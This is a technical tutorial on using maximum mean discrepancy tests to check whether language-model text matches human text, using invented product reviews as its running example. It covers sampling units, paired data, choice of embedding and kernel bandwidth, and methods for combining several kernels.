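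Refusals are part of a model's output. If 3% of requests for a review produce an apology instead, a user who makes 10,000 requests will get about 300 apologies. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) discarded a text for all six of its models whenever any one of them failed to continue it sensibly. This keeps the six collections comparable but limits them to prompts that every model could handle. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* avoids this problem by keeping every output. A team that discards refusals should report how many there were.

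Duplicates should be removed only when they are collection errors. If a model gives the same review in 300 of 1,000 outputs, removing the repeats leaves 701 reviews and hides the model's most obvious fault. The team is then, in effect, testing the model with a filter it doesn't have. Among the human texts, "Great product" should appear forty times if forty customers wrote it, but a single review that the scraper saved twice should count once.

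### Comparing overall or prompt by prompt

Suppose customers love a kettle and hate a toaster, while the model's reviews of each product are half positive and half negative. The human and model samples each contain 500 short reviews of each product.

| Share of praise | Kettle | Toaster | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Model | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the reviews are as short as "Love it" and "Broke in a week", the two overall distributions are identical, and no test on the pooled reviews can detect a difference. For the kettle reviews alone, the MMD is 0.57, with one feature for praise and one for complaints. Longer reviews usually make clear which product they describe, so the pooled distributions also differ, though perhaps only slightly.

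A difference in product mix can also create a gap between texts that match product by product. Suppose the model praises each product exactly as often as customers do, but the customer sample has 800 kettle reviews and 200 toaster reviews while the model sample has 500 of each. Overall praise is then 74% for customers and 50% for the model, which gives an MMD of 0.34. This difference is an artifact if the team chose the model's product mix, but it is real if the model chose which products to review.

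The two effects can mix in practice. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, simulated the technology section of Voat, a forum similar to Reddit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated opening posts were almost four times as toxic as the real ones (0.116 against 0.031), while the simulated comments were less toxic than real comments. The overall averages were closer, at 0.143 in the simulation and 0.119 on the real forum, and taken alone they suggest only that the simulated users were a little too hostile.

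An overall comparison suits a team that will use the generated texts as one collection, for instance to train a classifier, while a comparison within prompts suits a team that wants the model to answer each request as people would. Comparing within prompts takes more human data, because one human answer per prompt doesn't show how much answers to that prompt vary. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that most compared their output with human data, but fewer than half checked the output's variance. A team with few answers per prompt can still pool the evidence across prompts, for example with a kernel that compares only texts written to the same prompt. *Extending Kernel Testing To General Designs* (Ozier-Lafontaine, Arsenteva and colleagues, 2024) instead writes each mean embedding as a sum of effects, which a team could use to separate the effect of the writer (human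 or model) from the effect of the product.

### Counting independent units

The standard test assumes that each text is drawn independently. Ten reviews by one customer are not independent, because they share that customer's vocabulary and tone, and the same problem arises with ten posts from one thread.

The kernel shows how much precision this costs. Let a be the average of k(x, x), b the average similarity between texts by different authors, and w the average similarity between two texts by the same author. With N texts, n from each author, the expected squared distance between the sample's mean embedding and the true one is

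(a − b)/N × [1 + ρ(n − 1)], where ρ = (w − b)/(a − b).

Dividing N by the factor in brackets gives the effective sample size. This factor has the same form as the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, credits to the survey statistician Kish.

Pagan and colleagues drew 20 replies from each of 250 users of X, 5,000 in all. Suppose a is 1, b is 0.50 and w is 0.55. Then ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the 5,000 replies are equivalent to about 1,700 from different people. Ordinary label shuffling ignores this dependence because it splits up each user's replies. Even if a model supplied 5,000 independent replies from the right distribution, the squared distance between the human and model replies would be about twice as large, on average, as in the shuffles. The p-values would be too small, so a perfect model could easily fail the test.

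Measured design effects can be larger still. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, analysed 8,830 responses to 350 repeated prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, which gives a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716. The study reports that its published confidence intervals were therefore about 2.3 times too narrow.

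The unit of analysis depends on the question. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that repeated answers to one prompt, each in a fresh session, may be independent draws from the model's answers to that prompt. They are enough for a conclusion about that prompt, but the unit is the prompt when the conclusion is about prompts in general. In a simulated forum, users react to one another, so the unit is a whole run. Tomašević and colleagues therefore ran their simulation 30 times and compared the runs with 30 separate 30-day periods of the real forum.

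The simplest solution is to keep only one text per author and per prompt. If that discards too much data, the shuffling has to keep each group intact, for example by moving all of an author's texts together.

### Paraphrases and other pairs

When a model rewrites human texts, each output is paired with its source. This dependence between the two samples has the opposite effect to the one above. Suppose unrelated reviews have an average similarity of 0.5, a review and its paraphrase have 0.8, and k(x, x) is 1. With 1,000 pairs and no true difference in distribution, the biased estimate of the squared MMD averages 2 × (1 − 0.8)/1,000 = 0.0004. Ordinary shuffling ignores the pairing and gives about 0.001, the usual bias for independent samples of this size. The distance between the original samples then looks unusually small, and the test will miss differences that it could have found.

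In the simplest test for a paired design, the team keeps partners together and swaps the labels "human" and "model" within randomly chosen pairs. *Hypothesis testing for matched pairs with missing data by maximum mean discrepancy* (Matabuena, Félix and colleagues, 2022) develops an MMD test for pairs and applies it to blood-sugar measurements taken from the same people five years apart. This test uses random weights for the complete pairs and shuffles only the measurements without a partner.

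Park and colleagues used such pairs in their study of paraphrases. They collected 32,084 reviews of 446 Manhattan hotels, along with about 42,000 single sentences from CNN articles, Quora and the question-answering dataset SQuAD2. GPT-3.5 paraphrased every text and then paraphrased its own paraphrase, at five temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. They reasoned that if the model writes as people do, the first paraphrase should differ about as much from the original as from the second paraphrase.

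Park and colleagues used a test based on clustering instead of the MMD. They clustered the vectors of the originals into two to five clusters, and did the same separately for the second paraphrases. They then assigned each first paraphrase to one cluster from each set and measured its distance from the center of each. They tested whether the differences between the two distances averaged zero, and obtained the null distribution by flipping the signs of the differences at random.

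For the hotel reviews, the test rejected in 19 of 20 combinations of temperature and number of clusters. Across all four datasets it rejected in 70 of 80, and nine of the ten exceptions came from CNN or SQuAD2 sentences.

As a control, GPT-3.5 paraphrased the originals a second time at the same settings, and the test compared the two sets of paraphrases. The two sets should not differ, so about 4 of the 80 tests should reject at a level of 0.05, but 24 did. A likely reason is that the clusters depend on all the texts at once, while the sign flips leave the clusters unchanged. An energy-distance test, which ignores the pairs, rejected in 15 of 20 comparisons of the same two sets. Ignoring the pairs should make a test reject too rarely, so the two sets were probably generated or processed differently. The contrast between 70 and 24 rejections still suggests that the model's paraphrases differ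 from human text, but the individual p-values are not reliable.

Paraphrases also keep the complaints, the products and even the occasional courier story from the human reviews, so a model that paraphrases well may still do badly when it has to invent reviews.

### Holding back human text and deciding in advance

The team should hold back a second human sample of the same size and run the same test on the two human samples. Comparing 1,000 human reviews with 1,000 model reviews therefore requires 2,000 human reviews, all by different customers. Neither human sample may contain texts the team used as prompt examples or to train the model. Tomašević and colleagues, for instance, set their simulation's parameters with 10 periods of forum data and used 30 separate periods for comparison.

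The control should split the human texts at random unless the comparison between human and model texts has a particular structure. Milička and colleagues compared the first and second parts of their human texts and found a significant shift in English, where the second parts were less conversational. A control that compares first parts with second parts therefore measures both that shift and chance variation.

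Each choice above gives the team a chance to try again until the result looks right, which makes false rejections more likely than the level allows. Before computing any distance, the team should write down:

- the reference population, its dates, and the rules for leaving texts out
- the model version, all prompts and the sampling settings
- the treatment of long texts, refusals and duplicates
- whether the comparison is overall or within prompts
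- the independent unit, any pairing, and the number of units on each side
- which human texts are for prompts, for the main test and for the control
- the embedding model, the kernel, the level, and the smallest difference that would matter in practice

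## Choosing the embedding model

The test compares only the vectors, so it can't detect a difference in the text that the embedding model removes. If the embedding model gave "It works" and "It never works" the same vector, a language model that matched the customers' text except for swapping those two sentences would produce the same distribution of vectors as the customers. The test couldn't detect the swap with any kernel or sample size.

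### From vectors back to texts

An embedding model e maps each text x to a vector e(x). Combining e with a characteristic kernel k on vectors gives a kernel on texts, k(e(x), e(x′)). Mukherjee and Chang prove that this kernel is also characteristic if e is *injective*, meaning that different texts always get different vectors.

1. Suppose the human distribution P and the model's distribution Q differ. There are only countably many possible texts, so at least one text t has a different probability under P than under Q.
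2. No other text has the vector e(t), so this vector is exactly as probable as the text t. The two distributions of vectors therefore differ as well.
3. Because k is characteristic, the MMD between the distributions of vectors is above zero.
4. The formula for the squared MMD contains only kernel values, so the composed kernel gives the same number for the texts.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved injectivity for decoder-only language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If training starts from random parameters, then with probability one, any two different inputs within the model's length limit have different vectors at their last token. They also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two inputs with the same vector. Rounding the parameters to save memory can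 still give two inputs the same vector.

Many embedding models don't meet these conditions, most obviously because they truncate long texts. The sentence embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 processes only the first 384 tokens, as a maintainer confirmed in answer to paulmoonraker's question *max model size / max seq length*. Two reviews that differ only after that point get the same vector. Newer models accept longer texts, and Qwen gives a limit of 32,000 tokens for its Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The team should count the tokens in both sets of reviews before choosing a model, because truncation can cut the endings off most reviews in one set but few in the other.

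Splitting a long text into chunks and averaging their vectors avoids truncating the text but loses the order of the chunks. Whether texts are truncated or chunked can also change which embedding model scores best. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) reran an earlier multilingual comparison both ways in *STEB*, a benchmark for embeddings of writing style. The model MSR came first with truncation, while StyleDistance and CISR did best with chunks.

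Most embedding models also average over the tokens within a text. Older word vectors such as GloVe give each word one fixed vector, so shuffling the words leaves the set of vectors unchanged, as *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) points out. "The kettle outlived the toaster" and "The toaster outlived the kettle" therefore have the same average. Current encoders compute each token's vector from its context, so word order affects the average.

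Averaging could still give the same embedding to two texts whose token vectors have the same mean but a different spread. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) scored this loss from 0 to 1 on 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. The average loss was 0.396 for BERT, an encoder not trained for text similarity, and 0.018 for GTE, a version of BERT fine-tuned for it. Fine-tuning reduced the loss in seven of the eight models, but increased it from 0.242 to 0.313 in the eighth, all-MiniLM-L12-v2.

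### Different vectors can still be too close

Injectivity guarantees only that the true MMD is nonzero when the two distributions differ. With 1,000 reviews from each side, the team needs it to be well above what chance alone would produce.

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) shows that texts with different meanings can have very similar vectors. For each of some 83,000 passages, a language model wrote a near-copy with one fact changed and a faithful rewrite in a different style. For 99.58% of 8,327 test passages, a small embedding model placed the near-copy closer than the rewrite to the original. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the near-copies and 0.827 for the rewrites. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which explains part of the gap, but the near-copies were also closer on average in the quarter of passages whose rewrites were lengthened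 least.

If a language model reproduces customers' reviews with one fact wrong in each, the vector for each altered review might have a cosine of 0.992 with the vector for the original. For vectors of length one, that means a squared distance of 0.016, so the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 is at most 0.016. It would normally be far smaller, because different errors shift the vectors in different directions and the shifts partly cancel in the mean embedding. The test could easily miss a model that gets something wrong in every review.

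### How far an error in the kernel can move the MMD

Mukherjee and Chang also bound how much an approximate embedding can change the squared MMD. If the kernel values from two embeddings differ by at most ε for every pair of texts, then each of the three averages in the squared MMD changes by at most ε. The average across the two sources counts twice, so the squared MMD changes by at most ε + ε + 2ε = 4ε.

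In the earlier example, the squared MMD is 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.10. If ε is 0.01, errors could raise it to 0.31 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.14 or lower it to 0.29 + 0.49 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.06. For a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ, an error of at most η in the squared distances between vectors changes the squared MMD by at most 2η/σ².

The bound of 0.04 is larger than the 0.027 that Mukherjee and Chang measured between Impressionist and Realist paintings, though they describe it as a safety guarantee because it is small beside the largest possible value of 2. It is useful for small numerical changes, such as storing vectors at lower precision, but not for comparing two embedding models, because similarities can then change by 0.5 or more, which makes 4ε at least 2.

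### What current embedding models encode

Text length affects some embedding models strongly and others weakly. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words, then 20, and so on up to 150, and measured the average cosine similarity between comments at each length.

| Encoder | 10 words | 150 words |
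|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, no training for similarity | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE, trained for similarity | 0.452 | 0.612 |

The third encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no clear trend. Training an encoder for similarity therefore doesn't guarantee that length won't affect its embeddings. *SPARTA* (2025) found that one entry of the embedding vector in SONAR, another text encoder, had a correlation of −0.956 with length. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) looked for such an entry in a smaller encoder and found none.

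Liu reported that conservative Reddit users' comments became more alike after late 2022, relative to those of liberal users. Liu and Shu later replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, and 81% of that difference remained. A team can adapt this check by drawing a human sample whose lengths match the model's reviews and testing it against an ordinary human sample. Any distance beyond chance comes from length and whatever varies with it in human writing, such as the anger of customers who write long complaints. The team can also compare only texts of similar length.

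*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that text encoders still struggle with negation, though fine-tuning on synthetic examples helps. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared how far a sentence's vector moves when the sentence is negated and when noise is added to it. A good embedding should move the vector further for the negation. Some did, but FastText, an older model built on word vectors, moved it further for the noise, and the separation weakened as sentences grew longer. A team that cares whether its model's reviews contain the right share of negative verdicts should first test the embedding on a few dozen sentences altered in these two ways.

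### Semantic embeddings, style embeddings and hidden states

Most general-purpose embedding models are *semantic*, meaning they learn to place texts with similar content close together. *Style embeddings* place texts written in a similar way close together, usually by training on texts from the same author as examples. Another option is to use a language model's *hidden states*, the internal vectors it computes while processing a text.

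| Representation | Most likely to reveal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic embedding | Missing complaints, a narrow range of topics | Weak response to tone, phrasing and small factual errors |
| Style embedding | Uniform phrasing, formality, punctuation | Sensitivity to topic, or weak response to a change in opinions |
| Hidden states | Traces of machine generation | A few dominant directions that may reflect length |

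In the running example, a semantic embedding should detect that the repetitive reviews contain no furious paragraphs about couriers. A style embedding is better for detecting that every review has the same polite rhythm. Kernels computed directly on strings can also compare wording.

The difference between semantic and style embeddings is large. Rivera Soto and colleagues compared 40 models on 96 datasets covering authorship, formality, machine text and other aspects of style, and gave each model an overall score on a scale from 0 to 100. The best style embedding, LUAR-CRUD, scored 50.8. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the leading models on general-purpose benchmarks, scored 34.7, slightly less than simple counts of function words such as "the" and "you", which scored 36.5.

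A style embedding can respond to topic as well as style. An author often writes about the same subjects repeatedly, so a model trained to recognize authors also learns their subjects, a problem that *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) calls well documented. StyleDistance reduces the problem by training on synthetic texts with matched content and different styles. It scored 44 in a STEB task that penalizes matching texts by topic, while two versions of LUAR scored about 20. StyleDistance is the safer choice if the team wants to know whether style differs apart from content, though its score suggests it may still often confuse the two.

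No embedding is best on every kind of machine text either. On ordinary AI-written texts, DeBERTa-v3-large had the highest score in STEB, 36, followed by StyleDistance with 30. On texts altered to evade detection, DeBERTa and a style embedding called STAR both scored 100. Altered texts should be harder, yet these scores were higher, so the results probably depend heavily on the datasets. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute DeBERTa's lead to its original training, which included spotting words that another model had substituted. Length may also have helped, because STEB keeps texts at their natural length.

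Human and machine texts can differ in spread as well as in average position. Zanotto and Aroyehun (2025), in *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts*, compared human texts with the output of 11 language models in eight domains and found that linguistic features varied more among the human texts. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Human Texts Are Outliers*, measured average cosine distances of 0.30 between machine texts, 0.47 between human texts, and 1.60 between human and machine texts. An average above 1 means that the vectors tend to point in opposite directions, so the encoder's training had probably already separated the two groups. A team may use such an encoder only if it was not trained on the texts being tested.

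In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that a linear boundary separates the hidden states of human and machine texts from about the sixth layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A linear classifier needed fewer than 100 labelled texts to come close to its best performance. The hidden states of machine texts also occupied a narrower region with fewer dimensions.

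Yet hidden states from similar language models scored poorly in STEB, at around 37. Most STEB tasks use the raw similarity between vectors, whereas Quaremba and colleagues trained a classifier to find the useful direction. An MMD test with a standard kernel is closer to STEB because it weights every direction by how much the vectors vary along it. Larger variations unrelated to who wrote the text can therefore hide a consistent difference.

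The team can narrow the choice using only human texts. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) compared four embeddings on 319 forum posts by 30 students, based on how well each separated pairs of posts by the same student from pairs by different students. StyleDistance, reduced to 128 dimensions, did best. A shop could run the same comparison on reviews by its regular reviewers, or remove half the complaints from a spare sample of human reviews and see which embedding detects the change. Neither check uses the model's reviews, so neither biases the main test.

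### Vector length and narrow spaces

Many pipelines divide each vector by its length so that all have length one. The squared distance between two vectors is then 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine similarity, and the Gaussian kernel becomes exp(−(1 − c)/σ²). Normalizing discards the original length, which rarely matters for embeddings trained with cosine similarity but may carry information in hidden states. The team should therefore decide before the test whether to normalize.

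Some embedding models use only a narrow part of the embedding space. Liu and Shu found that random Reddit comments had an average cosine similarity of 0.924 with DeBERTa and 0.111 with all-mpnet-base-v2. At these cosines, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1 gives values of about 0.93 and 0.41. Nearly all DeBERTa vectors would therefore count as alike, so a bandwidth that works well for one embedding model can be useless for another.

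The narrowness alone is harmless if the bandwidth is scaled to the distances. Adding the same vector to every text's embedding changes no distances, so it leaves the Gaussian kernel's MMD unchanged. A few dominant directions are a more serious problem. In DeBERTa, ten directions accounted for 66% of the variance between comments, compared with 21% to 23% in the two encoders trained for similarity. When such directions correlate with text length, as they did in Liu and Shu's data, the test mostly detects differences in length.

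A common remedy is to subtract the average vector (centring) and then rescale every vector to length one again. Liu and Shu show that this can reverse a real result. They used three encoders to reanalyse 293 short stories from an experiment in which some writers received an idea from an AI. Under all three encoders, stories by writers who got one idea were more alike than those by unaided writers when compared using the original vectors, but less alike after centring and rescaling. The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the overall average, so subtracting it left short vectors, and rescaling these to length one magnified small, mostly random differences. Centring without the second rescaling avoids the problem.

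### Reducing the number of dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the vectors vary most and keeps only the first few. This can remove noise, and Quaremba and colleagues cut hidden states from 4,096 dimensions to 100 with almost no loss in detection. But PCA ranks directions by total variance, regardless of whether the two sources differ along them. It may therefore drop a direction that captures a small pattern found in all of the model's reviews.

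The team should not fit the PCA to the human sample alone and then use that sample in the test, because the test will reject too often. Suppose the team fits two dimensions to three human reviews whose vectors are at right angles to one another. Their reduced vectors form the corners of a triangle, but any new review at right angles to all three ends up exactly in the middle, whoever wrote it. A set of such new reviews would then look completely different from the first three, even if people wrote them all. With 1,000 reviews the effect is weaker, but the human sample still appears more spread out than a fresh human sample would.

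Fitting the PCA to the pooled reviews without their labels solves this, because shuffling the labels then doesn't change the reduction. Fitting it to separate texts also works. Some newer embedding models make fitting unnecessary. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, for example, can produce embeddings of any size from 32 to 1,024.

UMAP is a nonlinear alternative. It links each vector to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points in fewer dimensions so that linked points stay together and unlinked ones move apart. If human and model reviews mostly have neighbours from their own group, few links connect the groups, and UMAP may place them far apart even when the original gap was narrow. UMAP also adjusts for the local spacing of the points, so the size of a gap in the reduced space is only weak evidence of its original size.

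Mukherjee and Chang used UMAP with 64 dimensions in their main analyses. When they checked the effect of UMAP on images of digits, the squared MMD changed most with two dimensions, and the average change fell below 0.1 with ten dimensions. That is still a large error for a team trying to measure a squared MMD of 0.03. A test on UMAP vectors can be valid if the team fits UMAP to the pooled texts, in random order and without labels. To report the size of the difference, the team should use the MMD of the original vectors.

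### False rejections, power and a second embedding

A poor embedding does not by itself cause false rejections. If the customers' reviews and the model's reviews come from the same distribution, then so do their vectors, because the same fixed function is applied to every review. Shuffling the labels therefore correctly estimates how large the distance would be by chance. In the extreme case, an embedding that assigns every text the same vector gives a distance of zero in every shuffle and a p-value of 1, so the test never rejects.

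The guarantee against false rejections doesn't extend to the test's power, which depends on the embedding. When Mukherjee and Chang compared handwritten 4s and 9s with six images of each, the test detected the difference in 8% of trials using raw pixels and in 99% using features from a trained network. The guarantee also requires independent texts and an embedding chosen in advance.

Testing with both a semantic embedding and a style embedding covers more kinds of difference than testing with either alone. Two semantic embeddings would mostly detect the same differences. But running two tests, each at a level of 0.05, can have up to a 10% chance of at least one false rejection. The team should therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which halves the level for each test, and reject only if at least one p-value is at or below 0.025. The correction works however strongly the two tests are related.

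Suppose the p-values are 0.30 for the semantic embedding and 0.01 for the style embedding. The team rejects the null hypothesis because of the style result, but it has not shown that the content matches. If the style p-value had been 0.04, the team would not have rejected the null hypothesis, although it would have if it had planned only the style test. Holm's version of the correction recovers some of this lost power, because once the smaller p-value passes at 0.025, the larger one only needs to pass at 0.05.

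## Choosing or training the kernel

The linear kernel compares only the average embedding of each set of texts and has no bandwidth to set. It works well when the model's texts all differ from human ones in the same direction, for instance by being more polite, but it cannot detect a difference that leaves the average unchanged.

Suppose half of the human texts lie at −1 and half at +1, and all the model's texts lie at 0. The linear MMD is zero, as in the earlier example of raves, complaints and lukewarm reviews. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/2), the squared MMD is (1 + e⁻²)/2 + 1 − 2e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.355.

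The example is extreme, but machine texts often vary less than human ones, and a model can lose variety without moving its average much.

### The bandwidth and the median heuristic

A Gaussian kernel only helps if its bandwidth σ suits the data. If σ is tiny, any two different reviews have a similarity near 0, and the unbiased estimate stays near zero regardless of the reviews' labels. If σ is very large, the kernel is approximately 1 − d²/(2σ²) for two reviews a distance d apart, and the squared MMD is approximately the squared distance between the two averages, divided by σ². The test then misses differences between distributions with the same average, as it does with a linear kernel. In the example above, raising σ from 1 to 10 cuts the squared MMD from 0.355 to 0.00007.

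The usual rule is the *median heuristic*, which sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of texts in the pooled data. Two texts at that distance have a similarity of e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61. Some programs write the kernel as exp(−d²/γ²), which gives 0.37 under the same rule, so a team should report its formula as well as its bandwidth. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the pooled median, so the rule causes no extra false rejections. But Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, note that no theory explains when the heuristic is a good choice.

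Setting the kernel bandwidth to the median distance between texts fails when most of the variation among texts is unrelated to the difference between the sources. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) includes experiments on artificial data of this kind, called Blobs, in which the two distributions differ on a smaller scale than the main variation.

Reviews can have the same structure, because they cluster by product. Suppose there are ten equally common products, and the reviews of each form a tight group ten units from every other group. Within each group, the model's reviews lie at the centre, and the customers' reviews lie 0.5 units to either side of it along one additional direction. Nine in ten pairs of reviews are for different products, so the median distance between reviews is about 10.

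| Bandwidth | True squared MMD | Typical chance variation, 1,000 texts per side |
|---|---|---|
| 10, the median | 0.000003 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.0006 |

At the median bandwidth, random variation is about a hundred times as large as the difference, so the test has almost no chance of detecting it. At a bandwidth of 0.5, the test is almost certain to detect it. In this case the team could also solve the problem by taking the median distance only over pairs of reviews of the same product. That isn't possible when the irrelevant variation comes from something the team hasn't recorded, such as the customer's age.

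### What happens in high dimensions

The error of an MMD estimate doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, and people have often taken this to mean that the test works well in high dimensions. Reddi and colleagues show that it doesn't follow, because the true MMD can shrink. Take two normal distributions with standard deviation s in each of D directions and centres a distance δ apart. When δ is small, the Gaussian kernel gives

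MMD² ≈ δ² / (σ²(1 + 2s²/σ²)^(D/2 + 1)).

Let s and δ both be 1. With the bandwidth at the median, roughly √(2D), the squared MMD is 0.028 in 10 dimensions, 0.0030 in 100 and 0.0003 in 1,000. With the bandwidth left at 1, it would be about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ in 100 dimensions. When the bandwidth follows the median, chance variation also shrinks, but only in proportion to 1/√D. Detecting the same shift therefore takes roughly ten times as many texts in 1,000 dimensions as in 10.

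Published simulations had disagreed about whether power falls as dimension increases, largely because the problem got harder or easier as dimensions were added. For example, shifting one distribution's centre by 1 in every coordinate moves the two distributions further apart with each new dimension, but shifting it in only one coordinate doesn't. Reddi and colleagues propose keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how hard two distributions are to tell apart, constant as dimension increases. When they did this, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried.

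The median heuristic did best for normal distributions, but much larger bandwidths did better for Laplace distributions with the kernel exp(−d/γ). I suspect this is because the kernel and the median use different distances. The paper's derivation for the Laplace kernel adds up the differences in each coordinate, which gives distances that grow like the dimension D, while the median it describes grows like √D, as straight-line distances do. Taking the median of the distances the kernel actually uses would give a bandwidth close to the size that worked best.

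These examples have equal variance in every direction. Text vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so using a 1,000-dimensional embedding should reduce the test's power less than the formula suggests.

When there are far more dimensions than texts, the test also detects fewer kinds of difference. Gao and Shao (2021), in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, describe earlier results showing that MMD permutation tests then respond mainly to differences in averages and in total variance. This happens because nearly all pairs of texts are about equally far apart, and over such a narrow range of distances a smooth kernel is almost a linear function of squared distance, as it is with a very large bandwidth. Gao and Shao prove that a standardised MMD can also detect differences in correlations and finer features if the dimension is only moderately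 high for the sample size. A team with 200 reviews and 4,096 dimensions should therefore consider reducing the dimensions first.

### Differences in spread

When one set of texts is more varied than another, their distributions differ in spread, and the MMD can be weak at detecting this difference. Song and Chen (2020), in *Generalized kernel two-sample tests*, drew 50 observations from each of two 50-dimensional normal distributions and tested them with a Gaussian kernel at the median bandwidth.

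| Difference between the distributions | Power at level 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Mean shifted by 0.21 in every coordinate | 0.912 |
| The same shift, and 4% more variance | 0.886 |
| 10% more variance only | 0.071 |

Adding a second difference lowered the power slightly, and a difference in variance alone was almost undetectable. In high dimensions, texts from the more varied source lie far from one another and somewhat closer to texts from the less varied source. The average similarity within the more varied source is therefore lower than the average between the sources, and the average within the less varied source is higher. The MMD adds these two deviations, which have opposite signs and so offset each other, reducing the test's power.

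For example, suppose the average similarity is 0.30 between two customer reviews, 0.40 between two model reviews and 0.345 between a customer review and a model review. The within-source averages differ by 0.10, but the squared MMD is only 0.30 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.345 = 0.01.

Song and Chen's remedy, the GPK statistic, measures how far each within-source average is from its expected value under shuffling and counts deviations in either direction. GPK is the sum of two squared scores. One is equivalent to the ordinary MMD permutation test, and the other measures the difference between the two within-source averages when the samples are the same size. GPK had much higher power than the MMD when only the variance differed and similar power when only the mean differed. Its false-rejection rate stayed between 0.045 and 0.060.

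More data doesn't always fix this weakness. In *A Fast and Effective Large-Scale Two-Sample Test Based on Kernels*, Song and Chen (2021) ran simulations with 10,000 observations per sample, in which one distribution had twice the variance of the other in a single coordinate. A version of the MMD test that reduces computation by averaging results from small blocks of data still had low power. Song and Chen's test uses separate scores for location and spread, with a Bonferroni correction. A team that suspects its model's text is repetitive can do much the same by planning a second permutation test on the difference in average similarity and running each test at 0.025.

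### Combining several bandwidths

A team rarely knows the right bandwidth in advance. Trying ten bandwidths and reporting the smallest p-value would produce too many false rejections. A Bonferroni correction would prevent this by lowering the threshold for each p-value from 0.05 to 0.005, but that is stricter than necessary because neighbouring bandwidths give nearly the same result.

MMDAgg, the method from *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021), accounts for this overlap. According to *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), the test rejects if the MMD for any one kernel exceeds a specially chosen cut-off. The procedure has four steps.

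1. Compute the MMD at every bandwidth for the real labels and for many shuffles.
2. Give each bandwidth a provisional cut-off, so that only a small share of its shuffled values lie above it.
3. With a second set of shuffles, count how often at least one bandwidth exceeds its cut-off. Loosen or tighten all the cut-offs together until this happens in at most 5% of shuffles.
4. Reject if the real MMD exceeds its cut-off at one or more bandwidths.

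If all ten bandwidths gave identical results, each could use the full level of 0.05. If the results were unrelated, the cut-offs would be close to Bonferroni's. The guarantee on false rejections holds at any sample size. The bandwidths that reject also give a rough idea of the scale of the difference.

Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, instead merge the results into one number before testing. Their statistic is a soft maximum,

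(1/λ) log [average over kernels of exp(λ · MMD²ₖ/√Nₖ)],

where MMD²ₖ is the estimate for kernel k and Nₖ is the average of its squared values over pairs in the pooled data. Dividing by √Nₖ puts wide and narrow kernels on a comparable scale. If three kernels give normalised values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.09 and λ is 100, the statistic is 0.079, close to the largest value. A λ near zero would give the plain average, 0.04. One ordinary permutation test on the merged number then gives the p-value.

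*Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) explains why taking a plain maximum over kernels works less well. Adding kernels raises the maximum, even when they are irrelevant, and kernels with a large scale or variance can dominate it. Recomputing the maximum in every shuffle would still keep the false rejection rate at the chosen level, but the test would lose power to detect real differences.

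Both methods are still standard baselines. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) compares a new test with them, using 1,999 shuffles for MMD-FUSE and two sets of 1,999 resamples for MMDAgg. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) reports large gains in power from combining kernels but calls for a more principled way to select them. Five bandwidths, fixed in advance and ranging from a quarter of the median to four times the median, would be a sensible choice for the reviews.

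### Training a deep kernel

A Gaussian kernel applies the same distance scale everywhere, even if five-star reviews are densely packed and complaints are spread out. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, train a neural network to adapt the kernel to the data. Their kernel is

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] · q(x, y),

where φ is the network, κ is a Gaussian kernel on the network's output and q is a Gaussian kernel on the original vectors. The small constant ε keeps some of q in the kernel, so the test can still register a difference that the network ignores.

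Maximising the MMD itself would be a poor training objective. Multiplying the kernel by 100 multiplies the squared MMD by 100 but leaves the test unchanged. Liu and colleagues start from the power instead. With n texts on each side, let τ/√n be the standard deviation of the squared-MMD estimate when the distributions differ, and let r/n be the cut-off above which the test rejects. For large samples,

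power ≈ Φ(√n · MMD²/τ − r/(√n · τ)),

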